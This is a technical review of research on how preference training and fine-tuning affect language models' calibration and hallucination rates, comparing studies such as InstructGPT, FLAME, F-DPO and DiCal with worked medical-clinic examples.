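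Leng and colleagues also added the first repair to DPO, using a Mistral model already trained with DPO. ECE fell from 0.177 to 0.051 on the commonsense questions and from 0.432 to 0.257 on the professional exams. Ordinary DPO on the same extra data reduced ECE to 0.116 and 0.365 respectively, so part of the improvement came from the data. With the repair, ECE rose slightly on one science test, from 0.085 to 0.097. This time AUROC also improved, from 0.574 to 0.617 on the commonsense questions and from 0.497 to 0.545 on the professional exams.

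Both repairs avoid the work of collecting correct answers by using raters' preferences instead, so they depend on the raters being right. If raters chose the reassuring reply about ibuprofen, either repair would teach the model to state high confidence in it.

### The same data, three training methods

Xie and colleagues trained copies of one general-purpose model, Qwen3-4B, in three ways on the same 35,000 examples from seven question-answering tasks. The labels came from answer keys, not from raters. They trained the first copy with SFT on the right answers. They trained the second with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to each question and favours those that score above the group's average. They trained the third with DPO, using the right answer as the chosen response. The rejected response was a random wrong option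 or, for maths and trivia, an empty reply.

Confidence was computed from the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers. For multiple-choice tasks, it was the probability of the option the model picked, divided by the total probability of all the options. For maths and trivia, the model was asked whether its own answer was correct, and the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" were compared.

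| Version of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning and DPO make confidence less reliable, but these averages support that only weakly. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell with both methods. With GRPO, it fell by 0.028 while accuracy rose by 0.024, which suggests the model stayed about as confident as before and was right slightly more often. Its AUROC barely changed.

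Nearly all of the drop in AUROC after DPO comes from the maths problems, where it fell from 0.773 to 0.629. Averaged over the other six tasks, AUROC was 0.81 both before and after DPO, so the overall drop is weaker evidence of harm than it looks.

Qwen3-4B had already been through reinforcement learning at the company that made it, and it was badly calibrated before Xie and colleagues began. Their experiment shows that more reinforcement learning or DPO leaves much of the miscalibration in place and that SFT removes most of it, but it can't show how much harm reinforcement learning or DPO would do to a well-calibrated model. The test also favoured SFT, because the test questions came from the same seven tasks as the training examples.

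Xie and colleagues' detailed results illustrate sharpening. They sorted each task's answers by confidence into ten equal groups. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, the original model's average confidence in the least confident group was 94%, but only 55% of those answers were right. Average confidence in each of the other nine groups rounded to 100%, though their accuracy ranged from 65% to over 99%. After SFT, average confidence in the least confident group was 61%, and 58% of those answers were right.

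Such extreme values can still give an AUROC of about 0.8 because the small differences between them help rank right answers above wrong ones. An answer with a probability of 0.99999 is more likely to be right than one with 0.999, but no user would treat that difference as meaningful.

Sharpening can also make a model underconfident. On trivia questions without supporting documents, the GRPO model's probabilities moved towards both 0% and 100%. Its average confidence in one group of answers was 1%, but 44% of those answers were right.

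This matters to a clinic that wants to send doubtful answers to a pharmacist. Xie and colleagues built a similar system for trivia, in which the model looked up documents only when its confidence was below a threshold. Changing the threshold gave almost no control over how often the original model looked things up. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions looked up from 25% to 31% with that model, but from 2% to 84% with the SFT model. With the SFT model and a threshold of 0.7, looking up 58% of the questions gave 95% of the accuracy gain from looking up all of them.

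### Confidence in a model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, to compare the pretrained and finished versions of six open general-purpose models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The pretrained versions had an average ECE of 0.06 for computed confidence. The finished versions averaged 0.19 with plain-text questions and 0.22 in the chat format, in which markers show which text comes from the user and which from the model. All six finished versions were more accurate but less well calibrated than their pretrained versions. Since the finished versions had been through both SFT and later training, the comparison doesn't show which stage worsened calibration.

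Because the chat format had an effect, the researchers asked whether a model is more confident in an answer that appears to be its own. They showed each model a question with one of the four options as the answer, and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. The answer appeared in the model's part of the conversation in one version and in the user's part in the other.

| How the model gave its confidence | Extra confidence in "own" answer, six open models | GPT-5.2 |
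|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 11.2 points |
| Words from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 22.2 points |

Calibration was also worse for the models' "own" answers, with ECE 0.10 to 0.26 higher on average in the open models. The four options are mutually exclusive, so a model's confidence in them should total 100%. The total was 198% to 315%, depending on the method, when the options appeared as the model's answers, and 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's. The effect also appeared on maths problems, common misconceptions and exam questions without listed options.

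This is the opposite of sycophancy, which would make a model more confident in the user's answer. In the main test, the researchers inserted every answer option in turn, so the models had not written the answers themselves. An answer's position in the chat was apparently enough to change their confidence, although the wording of the questions also differed slightly. For example, when asking for a percentage, the researchers referred to "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other.

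Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest a remedy that needs no training. A developer can copy the model's answer into a new user message and ask for a confidence level there. The clinic would need a second, hidden query after each reply. This would not remove the cause of the overconfidence, and the study doesn't show whether that cause is preference training, SFT or the chat format itself.

The results also complicate Tian's early finding that verbalised confidence is the better calibrated of the two. In the chat format, stated percentages had an average ECE of 0.61, against 0.29 for the probability of "true". The two studies aren't directly comparable, because three of every four answers in this test were wrong, which penalises a model that states high confidence in everything. Still, developers can't assume that a stated percentage is more reliable.

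### Overconfidence without raters

If models became overconfident only because raters prefer assertive answers, training without raters would not harm calibration. In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) studied such training in two mathematics models, Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B and 7B. They trained the models with GRPO on 20,000 problems, giving 1 point for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

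For each problem, they sampled several solutions and measured how often a correct solution had a higher average probability per token than an incorrect one, a form of AUROC computed within a single question. This score fell steadily during training while accuracy rose. On problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, the 7-billion-parameter model ended at 0.54, so its confidence in a solution barely indicated whether the solution was correct.

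Wang and colleagues give a mathematical reason. They compare a right and a wrong solution to the same problem using t, the right solution's average log probability minus the wrong one's, which is positive when the model ranks the pair correctly. They show that GRPO pushes t up equally hard for every pair, regardless of its current value. Training therefore gains as much from widening an already large gap as from correcting a pair in the wrong order, so it can keep widening the gap on easy problems without correcting the model's confident mistakes.

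Their alternative gives each pair a weight of σ(−t / τ), with τ set to 0.5 for the larger model. A pair in the wrong order with t = −0.5 gets a weight of 0.73, and a pair in the right order with t = 1 gets 0.12, so the mistake counts about six times as much. They also leave out correct solutions to which the original model gives a very low probability, since these are likely to be lucky guesses, and wrong solutions to which it gives a very high probability, since these may contain only a small slip.

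With this method, AUROC on AIME 2025 was 0.79 for the larger model, compared with 0.54 with GRPO, and 0.78 for the smaller one, compared with 0.63. Accuracy was about the same or better. The improved ranking also helped when the researchers used confidence to choose among several solutions to the 2024 and 2025 problems. The larger model got 38.3% right, compared with 33.3% after GRPO.

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs via Calibration-Aware Reinforcement Learning* reports the same pattern in models that make decisions. Reinforcement learning on checked answers made them extremely overconfident. Supervised fine-tuning left them much better calibrated, even on questions unlike those in training, but raised accuracy less.

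One proposed explanation concerns models that reason before they answer. A triage model might write several sentences ending "so this message is urgent", then give its decision, "urgent". That final word repeats a conclusion the model has already written, so its probability is close to 100% however doubtful the reasoning was. Anyone who uses that probability as the model's confidence will find the model overconfident. A reward that acts directly on the probability of the decision word reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by up to 9 points at the same accuracy.

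These studies show that raters are not the only cause of sharpened probabilities. Sharpening can occur even when the labels are correct, because the reward depends on whether the answer is right and ignores how confident the model was. Raters probably matter more for verbalised confidence, where Leng and colleagues found a bias in the reward models themselves.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

An obvious remedy is to make the reward depend on confidence as well as correctness, but the form of the reward matters. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes subtracting a multiple of

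|p − c|

where p is the model's probability for its answer and c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This has the same flaw as the adjusted reward in PPO. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, a model with p = 0.7 loses 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 on average. A model with p = 1 loses only 0.30, so the penalty favours overconfidence. Squaring the difference, as the Brier score does, solves this. The average loss is then 0.21 at p = 0.7 and 0.30 at p = 1, and no other value of p does better than 0.7.

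Both penalties require a correct answer to compare with, which developers often don't have for open-ended text. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* suggests using agreement among several sampled answers, or among several models, as a substitute. But a model that repeats the same false claim every time would pass this check.

Two other designs train confidence separately from content. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), the model writes its reasoning and answer first, then a confidence figure after a special marker. Each part has its own reward, so a penalty for overconfidence affects the figure but not the reasoning. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) uses DPO for longer answers with many claims. Both answers in a pair make the same claims, but the chosen one states lower confidence in the false claims and higher confidence in the true ones. Here preference training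 reduces overconfidence, which fits the view that its effects depend on how the answers in each pair differ.

### Correcting confidence afterwards

Developers can also correct a model's probabilities without retraining it. The standard method, temperature scaling, divides the scores used to calculate the probabilities by a number called the temperature. If a model gives two options 95% and 5%, a temperature of 2 changes them to 81% and 19%. The order of the options stays the same, so the model's answers don't change. Developers normally choose the temperature using questions with known answers.

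*DiCal* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for known answers by using the pretrained version of the model as a guide, since it is usually better calibrated. This works well when the two versions give the same answer. When they disagree, the pretrained model's confidence refers to a different answer, so DiCal treats those questions separately. It first estimates the chance that one of the two answers is right, using the total probability the pretrained model gives them. It then estimates the chance that, if one of them is right, it is the finished model's answer, using the support each receives in the finished model's later layers. If the first figure is 80% and the second is 75%, the target confidence is 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%. DiCal sets the temperature for these questions to match such targets.

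On MMLU, this method reduced the ECE of Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose model, from 13.8% to 0.7% without changing any answers. It needs access to both versions of the model and their probabilities, which rules out many commercial services. It also corrects only computed confidence, so a clinic would still have to put the corrected figure into words for patients.

*BaseCal*, by Tan, Yang and colleagues, also relies on the pretrained model. The simpler of its two methods feeds the finished model's answer into the pretrained version and measures confidence as the average probability the pretrained version gives to the answer's tokens.

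Another option is to change the order of training. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, found that a version of Llama 3.1 8B was markedly overconfident after DPO, and that further fine-tuning on knowledge from the relevant field reduced the problem. However, a model trained further for accuracy can reach a point where it needs an explicit penalty to stay calibrated. Xie and colleagues also recommend a short round of SFT after reinforcement learning. For maths problems, they trained the model on its own solutions, because training it on the dataset's solutions cut its accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%. Many specialised models have SFT first and preference training last, which is worse for calibration.

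### Medical and legal models

No published study seems to compare a medical or legal model's calibration before and after preference training. Wang and colleagues trained specialised mathematical models, but they used checked answers, not preferences. Leng and colleagues' professional exam results cover medicine and law, but the models were general-purpose.

Luo and colleagues provide another indirect measure. They tested an earlier version of their method on finished general-purpose models answering medical exam questions. Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 16.9% on these questions, against 10.8% on MMLU. The method reduced the medical figure to 4.7%, and temperature scaling with known answers reduced it to 1.6%. For Gemma 3 27B, the ECE on medical questions was 37.1% before correction, 12.9% with their method and 6.9% with temperature scaling. A clinic that has a few hundred questions with checked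 answers would probably do better to use them for temperature scaling.

A specialised model could be better or worse than these. Training on a narrow field can make it more accurate, which reduces overconfidence if its confidence stays the same. But developers who train on a few thousand pairs with a low β may sharpen its probabilities on the questions it will face. Any team that uses DPO could easily measure the effect, because it already has the reference model. The team could ask both models the same questions with checked answers and compare ECE and AUROC.

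Exam questions also don't cover open-ended replies, for which confidence is harder to define. A reply about back pain might contain a correct warning, a doubtful dose and a guess about the cause, all in the same assured tone. From a single confidence figure for the whole reply, the patient could not tell which part to check.

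## Does preference training raise or lower hallucination?

If a clinic's model gives a patient a detailed reply, some of the details may be invented. Published studies disagree on whether preference training makes invented details more or less common. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the labels rewarded, which version of the model researchers used for comparison, and how they counted errors.

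### Three ways to count false claims

Suppose one in ten of the clinic model's factual claims is false, and errors occur independently. Before preference training, the model answers a question about warfarin with five claims. Raters like detail, so after training it makes fifteen.

| Reply | Claims | Share of claims that are false | False claims per reply, on average | Chance of at least one false claim |
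|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5 | 10% | 0.5 | 41% |
| Long | 15 | 10% | 1.5 | 79% |
| Long and slightly more accurate | 15 | 8% | 1.2 | 71% |

The model in the last row makes a smaller share of false claims than the one in the first row, but its replies contain more than twice as many of them. Hallucination therefore falls if measured as the share of claims that are false, but rises if measured as the number of false claims per reply. The number per reply matters more to a patient who acts on everything in the reply, although the extra true claims may be useful too.

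### What InstructGPT's results show

The best-known evidence that preference training reduces hallucination comes from InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues found that, in summaries and similar tasks, InstructGPT added information that was not in the input 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

GPT-3 had been through neither SFT nor RLHF, so this comparison combines the effects of both. In the results OpenAI published when it announced InstructGPT, the version with SFT alone made up information about 8% of the time, compared with 17% for InstructGPT. SFT therefore accounts for the whole improvement, and RLHF undid part of it.

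On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, InstructGPT instead did better than the SFT version, scoring 0.41 to its 0.21. RLHF apparently made the model less faithful to the text it was given but better at avoiding popular falsehoods.

### Longer answers with more false claims

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of longer answers in Llama 2 70B, a general-purpose model. The researchers trained it with SFT on 3,200 human-written answers, then with DPO. For DPO, the model supplied its own preference labels by scoring how well its answers to about 20,000 further prompts followed the instructions. The researchers then used FActScore, which automatically splits an answer into single claims and checks each one against reference texts.

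| Test | Share of claims correct, SFT and then DPO | Correct claims per answer | False claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 44.7%, 42.3% | 21.1, 24.6 | 26.8, 35.0 |
| Factual questions from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions | 38.6%, 41.6% | 16.7, 22.9 | 29.0, 34.6 |
| FAVA, a mixed set of questions that require knowledge | 54.4%, 52.9% | 21.2, 28.1 | 25.8, 26.8 |

DPO made the biographies 22% longer and the other answers more than 60% longer. On the AlpacaEval questions, the share of correct claims rose by three percentage points, but each answer also contained about six more false claims, as in the last row of the warfarin example. In the biographies, the share of correct claims fell and the number of false claims rose.

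The extra errors were clearest for obscure subjects. For Marianne McAndrew, a little-known actress, the DPO model wrote a detailed biography with many errors, while the SFT model wrote a shorter one. For Ji Sung, a better-known actor, both models wrote detailed, mostly correct biographies.

A model, rather than people, produced the labels in this experiment. Llama 2 Chat, which Meta trained on human preferences, had a similar problem. Its biographies averaged 43.6 false claims and 23.4 correct ones, yet in 66% of AlpacaEval comparisons an AI judge preferred its answers to the DPO model's. Meta's training data differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that human preferences caused the errors.

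### Facts the model doesn't know

Preference training can increase hallucination even when the preferred answers are more accurate. Lin and colleagues showed this in a smaller experiment, training Llama 2 7B to write biographies. The chosen answers came from the pretrained model with a search system, and the rejected ones came from the same model without it. Search raised the share of correct claims from 39% to 55%, so the labels mostly favoured the more accurate text.

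After SFT on the biographies written with search, 36% of the claims in the model's biographies were correct. After DPO on the pairs, this fell to 24%, and false claims per biography rose from 23.7 to 34.9. When both answers in each pair instead came from the model without search, and FActScore was used to pick the more accurate one, 42% of claims were correct after DPO.

The researchers attribute this to facts in the biographies written with search that the model doesn't know. Training on these biographies teaches the model to write in the same detail, but it can't search, so it invents the details. Imitating clinicians' summaries probably caused the same problem in the study by Seethakantha and colleagues, where unsupported and wrong statements doubled after SFT.

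Good labels may not be enough to prevent hallucination. Suppose a clinic pairs a pharmacist's replies with the model's own and always marks the pharmacist's as preferred. Every label may be correct, but if the pharmacist draws on facts that the model lacks, training may teach the model to make up similar ones. The clinic would avoid this by asking the pharmacist to choose between two of the model's own replies.

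In *The Dawn After the Dark*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a related effect in SFT. They started with 100,000 example instructions and removed those that were very easy or very hard for LLaMA 7B, an early general-purpose model from Meta, to predict. Compared with training the model on all 100,000, training it on the remaining 40,000 reduced the share of answers with at least one false statement from 66% to 57% on biomedical questions and from 64% to 50% on educational ones. The hard examples may have contained more unfamiliar facts, but the researchers did not test this, and they removed easy examples at the same time.

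### How much of the harm comes from SFT

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) followed four small general-purpose models, with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters, through each stage of training. They used about 100,000 examples from Anthropic's human preference data. They first trained each model to imitate the answers that raters preferred, then trained one copy of it with PPO and another with DPO.

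The models answered all 817 TruthfulQA questions, a test of truthfulness, in multiple-choice form with four or five options each. Accuracy fell by an average of 25% across the models and both methods. This is probably a relative fall, since the same summary reports a 150% rise in a bias score that can't go above 1. SFT caused most of the drop, so the result is only weak evidence that preference training itself makes models less truthful.

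Chaduvula and colleagues, who corrected preference data by swapping pairs, report similar figures for Qwen2.5 14B. Its TruthfulQA accuracy fell from 50.0% before their training to 47.2% after ordinary DPO, and much further, to 37.1%, after SFT.

Neither study's multiple-choice test measures how often a model invents facts in its own writing. A patient who asks an open question gets several paragraphs, which give the model many more chances to make a mistake than choosing an answer from a list.

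### Labels that reward accuracy

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) used preference training specifically to make models more accurate. They trained two general-purpose models, Llama 1 7B and Llama 2 7B, to write biographies and to answer questions about medical conditions, such as "What are the common symptoms of a stroke?" For the medical task, they trained the models on 150 conditions and tested them on 50 others.

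"Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality" sampled several answers to each question and used FActScore to check every claim against Wikipedia. It then trained the model with DPO on pairs of answers, preferring the one with the larger share of supported claims. This required no human preference labels, which saved a good deal of money. In an earlier project, professional fact-checkers took about nine minutes to check one biography, at a cost of roughly $4.

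The researchers also tried labels that needed no reference text. They turned each claim into a question, had Llama 1 answer it 20 times, and used the share of answers that agreed to estimate how likely the claim was to be true.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | Correct claims per medical answer | False claims per medical answer |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11.75 | 6.75 |
| Llama 2 Chat (Meta's RLHF) | 9.63 | 5.50 |
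| DPO, claims checked against Wikipedia | 12.53 | 3.47 |
| DPO, agreement among 20 answers | 11.41 | 4.80 |

With the Wikipedia labels, the number of false claims fell by almost half while the number of correct claims rose slightly, so the model didn't reduce its errors just by saying less. Labels based on agreement were less reliable. In Llama 1, training on them raised the number of false medical claims from 6.31 to 6.88, perhaps because the model often repeated the same mistake.

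Tian and colleagues used FActScore both to choose the training labels and to score the results of their main experiment, so the model might have learned to score well on FActScore without becoming more accurate. To test this, they paid people to check answers from Llama 1 against Wikipedia. The checkers judged 66% of the facts in the SFT model's medical answers to be correct, and 84% after DPO. This human check makes the result more convincing than most in this field.

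The gain was much smaller when training started from Llama 2 Chat, which already had RLHF. False claims per medical answer fell only from 5.50 to 5.25, and correct ones fell from 9.63 to 9.38. A clinic that adds this training to a finished chat model might therefore see little benefit. False claims in biographies fell more, from 6.41 to 4.06.

### Uneven gains across fields

Li, Chen and colleagues tested RLHF across five fields using HaluEval 2.0, their collection of 8,770 factual questions. They trained two old general-purpose models, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B. They call the method RLHF, but GPT-4 supplied the labels instead of human raters. GPT-4 listed the false statements in each answer and rewrote the answer, repeating this until it found no more or reached five rounds. The researchers then trained a reward model to score the rewritten answer above the original, and used its scores to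 train the language models with PPO.

The table gives the percentage of answers that contained at least one false statement.

| Field | Alpaca, before and after | Vicuna, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | 75.6, 67.0 | 72.6, 70.9 |
| Finance | 73.4, 70.1 | 73.1, 70.3 |
| Science | 48.0, 47.0 | 49.5, 48.5 |
| Education | 78.8, 64.0 | 70.8, 68.3 |
| Open-domain questions | 65.3, 55.3 | 64.5, 53.8 |

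The researchers concluded that RLHF helped most with biomedical and open-domain questions and least with science. The figures support this for open-domain questions and science. Only Alpaca's results support it for biomedicine, since Vicuna improved less there than in finance or education.

Some of the improvement probably came from shorter answers. The researchers noticed that the trained models wrote more concisely, and a shorter answer is less likely to contain a false statement simply because it makes fewer statements. The share of statements that were false fell less. In Alpaca's biomedical answers, it fell from 30.9% to 28.3%, and in its science answers it rose from 13.2% to 13.8%.

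GPT-4 also counted the errors in the final answers. It matched human annotators more than 90% of the time in each field, but it would tend to miss the same mistakes when scoring answers as when correcting them. For a clinic, search may be more effective than this kind of training. Giving the original Vicuna two web search results with each biomedical question reduced the share of answers with a false statement from 73% to 43%.

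### Repairing ordinary preference data

Most developers start from preference data that someone else collected for general use. F-DPO, the method that Chaduvula and colleagues used to correct such data, combines swapped pairs with a margin, λ, which applies when only the chosen answer is factual:

loss = −log σ( β × (m − λ) )

Here m measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely the chosen answer has become relative to the rejected one since training began. For all other pairs, λ is 0 and the loss is the ordinary DPO loss.

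Training pushes the two answers apart with a strength proportional to σ(β(λ − m)). In the main experiments, λ was 100. If β is 0.1, ordinary DPO starts at a strength of 0.5 and drops to 0.007 by the time m reaches 50. With the margin, the strength is above 0.99 at both points, so training keeps working on factual differences long after ordinary DPO would have almost stopped.

The researchers trained seven general-purpose models on about 45,000 pairs, some of which they made by inserting errors into correct answers. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers for factuality from 0 to 10, and the hallucination rate was the share of answers that scored below 5.

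| Training | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the developer's own | 42.4% | 7.2% | 25.8% |
| Ordinary DPO | 30.2% | 8.0% | 29.0% |
| DPO with swapped pairs | 28.0% | 3.6% | 26.0% |
| DPO with the margin | 15.0% | 3.2% | 23.4% |
| F-DPO (both changes) | 8.4% | 0.8% | 15.4% |

Of the seven models, Qwen3 8B had the largest fall in hallucination rate, from 42.4% to 8.4%. Most of that fall came from the margin, since swapping alone improved on ordinary DPO by only about two points. In Gemma 2 2B, the smallest of Google's models in the study, F-DPO raised the rate from the original model's 9.8% to 11.6%.

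These rates cover more than false statements. In one published example, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave a reply 1 out of 10 for factuality because it went along with a request to break into an agency's encrypted messages, and gave a refusal 9. Some of the apparent fall in hallucination may therefore be a rise in refusals of harmful requests. The judge's scores correlated well with human judgements on a sample of answers (0.8), but that doesn't show whether a higher score reflects greater accuracy or a refusal.

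### What accuracy costs in helpfulness

On F-DPO's own test set, GPT-4o-mini rated all seven models more helpful after training. Qwen3 8B's score rose from 4.8 to 7.1 on a ten-point scale. On AlpacaEval's 805 general instructions, six of the models scored at least as high as before training, but Qwen3 8B's score fell from 8.21 to 8.00, and the judge rated 6% of its answers inadequate, up from 4%.

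Chaduvula and colleagues say Qwen3 8B traded some helpfulness for a large drop in hallucination. But on AlpacaEval its hallucination rate also rose, from 1.7% to 3.0%, or from about 14 answers to 24. These numbers are small, but the model did not appear to gain accuracy there in return for the lost helpfulness. Its improvement may not carry over to questions unlike those in training. The other six models hallucinated less on AlpacaEval with F-DPO than with ordinary DPO.

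Lin and colleagues found a clearer drawback when they trained Llama 2 70B only on preference pairs chosen for accuracy. The number of false claims per biography fell to 23.9, compared with 35.0 after DPO for instruction following. But an AI judge preferred the more accurate model's answers on AlpacaEval only 41% of the time.

They largely removed this drawback by separating factual requests from others, such as requests for stories. For factual requests, SFT used the pretrained model's own answers instead of human ones, to avoid teaching it unfamiliar facts. DPO then used both kinds of preference pair, but used the accuracy pairs only for factual requests. The judge preferred the resulting model 51% of the time. The model's biographies averaged 28.5 false claims and contained more correct claims than before. The model also tended to write less about obscure people, and a clinic would probably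 want it to do the same for rare drugs.

Accuracy training can also change a model's tone. After Tian and colleagues trained Llama 1 on the Wikipedia labels, GPT-4 rated its answers as less conversational than the SFT model's in 78% of 40 comparisons. A patient may find such answers colder even if they are more reliable.

### The conflicting results side by side

| Training | What the labels rewarded | Compared with | Result |
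|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, RLHF | Mainly helpfulness, judged by people | SFT | Made-up information rose from 8% to 17% |
| Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, PPO and DPO | Helpfulness and harmlessness, judged by people | Model before SFT | TruthfulQA accuracy fell by 25%, mostly at SFT |
| Lin and colleagues, ordinary DPO | Following instructions, judged by the model itself | SFT | False claims per biography rose from 26.8 to 35.0 |
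| Chaduvula and colleagues, ordinary DPO | General quality, judged by people and models | Developer's finished model | Hallucination rate rose in five of seven models |
| Chaduvula and colleagues, F-DPO | General quality, corrected for factuality by GPT-4o-mini | Developer's finished model | Hallucination rate fell in six of seven models |
| Li, Chen and colleagues, PPO | Fewer false statements, judged by GPT-4 | Model before PPO | Answers with a false statement fell in all five fields |
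| Tian and colleagues, DPO | Larger share of claims supported by Wikipedia | SFT | False claims per medical answer fell from 6.75 to 3.47 |

Whether hallucination rose or fell depended mostly on what the labels rewarded. It usually rose when raters judged overall quality, and usually fell when a person or an automated system had checked the facts. The small biography experiment is an important exception, because training on more accurate answers, written with search, made the model hallucinate more. InstructGPT is an exception in the other direction, because its score on TruthfulQA improved even though its raters judged overall quality.

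We can't tell from the table whether people or AI systems make better raters, because human labels appear mostly in the rows about helpfulness, while the rows about factual accuracy all depend on automatic checks. None of these experiments trained a model on pharmacists' or doctors' judgements of which answer was more accurate. The DPO experiments on clinical summaries, legal questions and regulations also built their pairs around errors or missing evidence.

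### Reasoning models trained on final answers

Even perfectly reliable labels can fail to prevent hallucination if they cover only part of what the model writes. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and developers often train them with a reward that depends only on whether the final answer is correct. A model could wrongly reason that ibuprofen makes the blood clot faster, correctly conclude that it is unsafe with warfarin, and earn the full reward, even though the working would mislead a patient who read it.

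In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary models from the same developers on three tests where higher scores are better. TruthfulQA and HalluQA measure how often a model's written answers are truthful, while in HaluEval the model judges which of two answers is correct.

| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.0 | 70.6 | 59.1 |
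| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 45.2 | 51.8 | 51.1 |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 62.6 | 53.1 |
| OpenAI o1 (reasoning) | 62.4 | 70.2 | 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 36.7 | 38.4 | 32.0 |
| Qwen 7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 6.9 | 11.6 | 3.1 |

Li and Ng conclude that reinforcement learning for reasoning greatly increases hallucination. DeepSeek's models fit this conclusion. But OpenAI's reasoning model did better than GPT-4o on all three tests, so the increase isn't inevitable, though all of these models are now old.

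The smaller Qwen model, which had the largest drop (last two rows), learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's text. This is SFT, so the drop isn't evidence about reinforcement learning. The model also scored 11.6% on a task where guessing between two answers would get about 50%, so it may often have failed to give a usable answer.

The researchers offer a mathematical explanation for the increase. Suppose a model gets a question right in a share p of its attempts, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In a simplified version of the training, wrong attempts produce no update and right ones produce an update of size v. The average update is p × v and its standard deviation is v × √(p(1 − p)), so the variation relative to the average is

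√((1 − p) / p)

This is 1 when p is 50% and about 10 when p is 1%. On hard questions, training therefore gets no signal for long stretches and occasionally makes a large jump, which makes it unstable. If the model is certain of a wrong answer, every attempt gets a reward of 0, so training doesn't move it towards the right one. Li and Ng also argue that a model has to keep trying varied answers to find one that gets a reward, and this variety increases the risk of false statements.

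These arguments explain why training on hard questions can fail, but they don't show that it makes a model less truthful. A simpler explanation is that the training doesn't reward truthful reasoning. When the researchers examined 200 HaluEval questions that DeepSeek-V3 got right and DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, they traced most of the errors to faulty reasoning steps.

Their remedy adds a reward for each sentence of the model's working. A checking program compares the sentence with a reference text and scores it 1 if the text supports it, −1 if the text contradicts it and 0 otherwise. The total reward is the score for the final answer plus the average score of the sentences. For example, if the right answer scores 1 and four sentences score 1, 1, 0 and −1, the total is 1.25. If an otherwise successful attempt contains a contradicted sentence, the method also reverses the direction of training for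 that sentence, so the model becomes less likely to write it.

After this training, Qwen2.5 7B's score rose from 38.2 to 58.4 on TruthfulQA and from 48.0 to 83.0 on HaluEval. It also did better on HaluEval and on maths problems than a copy trained only on final answers. A clinic could train a model the same way, with a drug reference as the text, if the reference covers the questions patients ask.

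### Specialised and general medical models

In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on medical text hallucinated more than general-purpose models on the Med-HALT benchmark. Med-HALT includes made-up medical questions, multiple-choice questions with no correct option, and requests for the titles of real research papers.

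The specialised models PMC-LLaMA and MedAlpaca hallucinated about 60% of the time, much more than general-purpose models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0. The specialised models' answers were also much less similar in meaning to the correct ones.

The comparison isn't a fair test of specialisation, because the medical models were built on Meta's early LLaMA models, while most of the general-purpose ones were among the strongest available at the time. Kim, Jeong and colleagues suggest that general reasoning ability matters more than medical data. This is plausible, but testing it would require comparing medical and general versions of the same base model. The study also provides little evidence about preference training, since the researchers describe the medical models as fine-tuned on papers, clinical text and question-answer sets.

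The scoring also leaves some incentive to guess. A wrong answer loses only 0.25 points, so even a random guess among four options would earn 0.06 points on average.

*Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) gives similar results, with medians of 76.6% hallucination-free answers for general-purpose models and 51.3% for medical ones. The medical models scored slightly higher on a broader measure of performance, 88.7% against 85.2%, but that difference could easily be due to chance. A hospital that compared only overall performance would have missed the difference in hallucination. The two hallucination medians seem to match those in a later version of the study by Kim, Jeong and colleagues, so they are probably not independent evidence.

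Specialised models don't necessarily do better at spotting hallucinations. *MedHallu* (2025) tested models on 10,000 medical questions and deliberately false answers. General-purpose models could detect the false answers better than medically fine-tuned ones when given relevant medical knowledge. Letting models answer "not sure" made their judgements more precise.

### How common hallucination is now

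Hallucination rates depend heavily on the questions asked, so there is no single current rate. Before F-DPO, Qwen3 8B's rate was 42.4% on one set of questions and 1.7% on another, with the same AI judge. Li, Chen and colleagues deliberately kept questions to which ChatGPT gave inconsistent answers, and warn that their rates may be far higher than in ordinary use.

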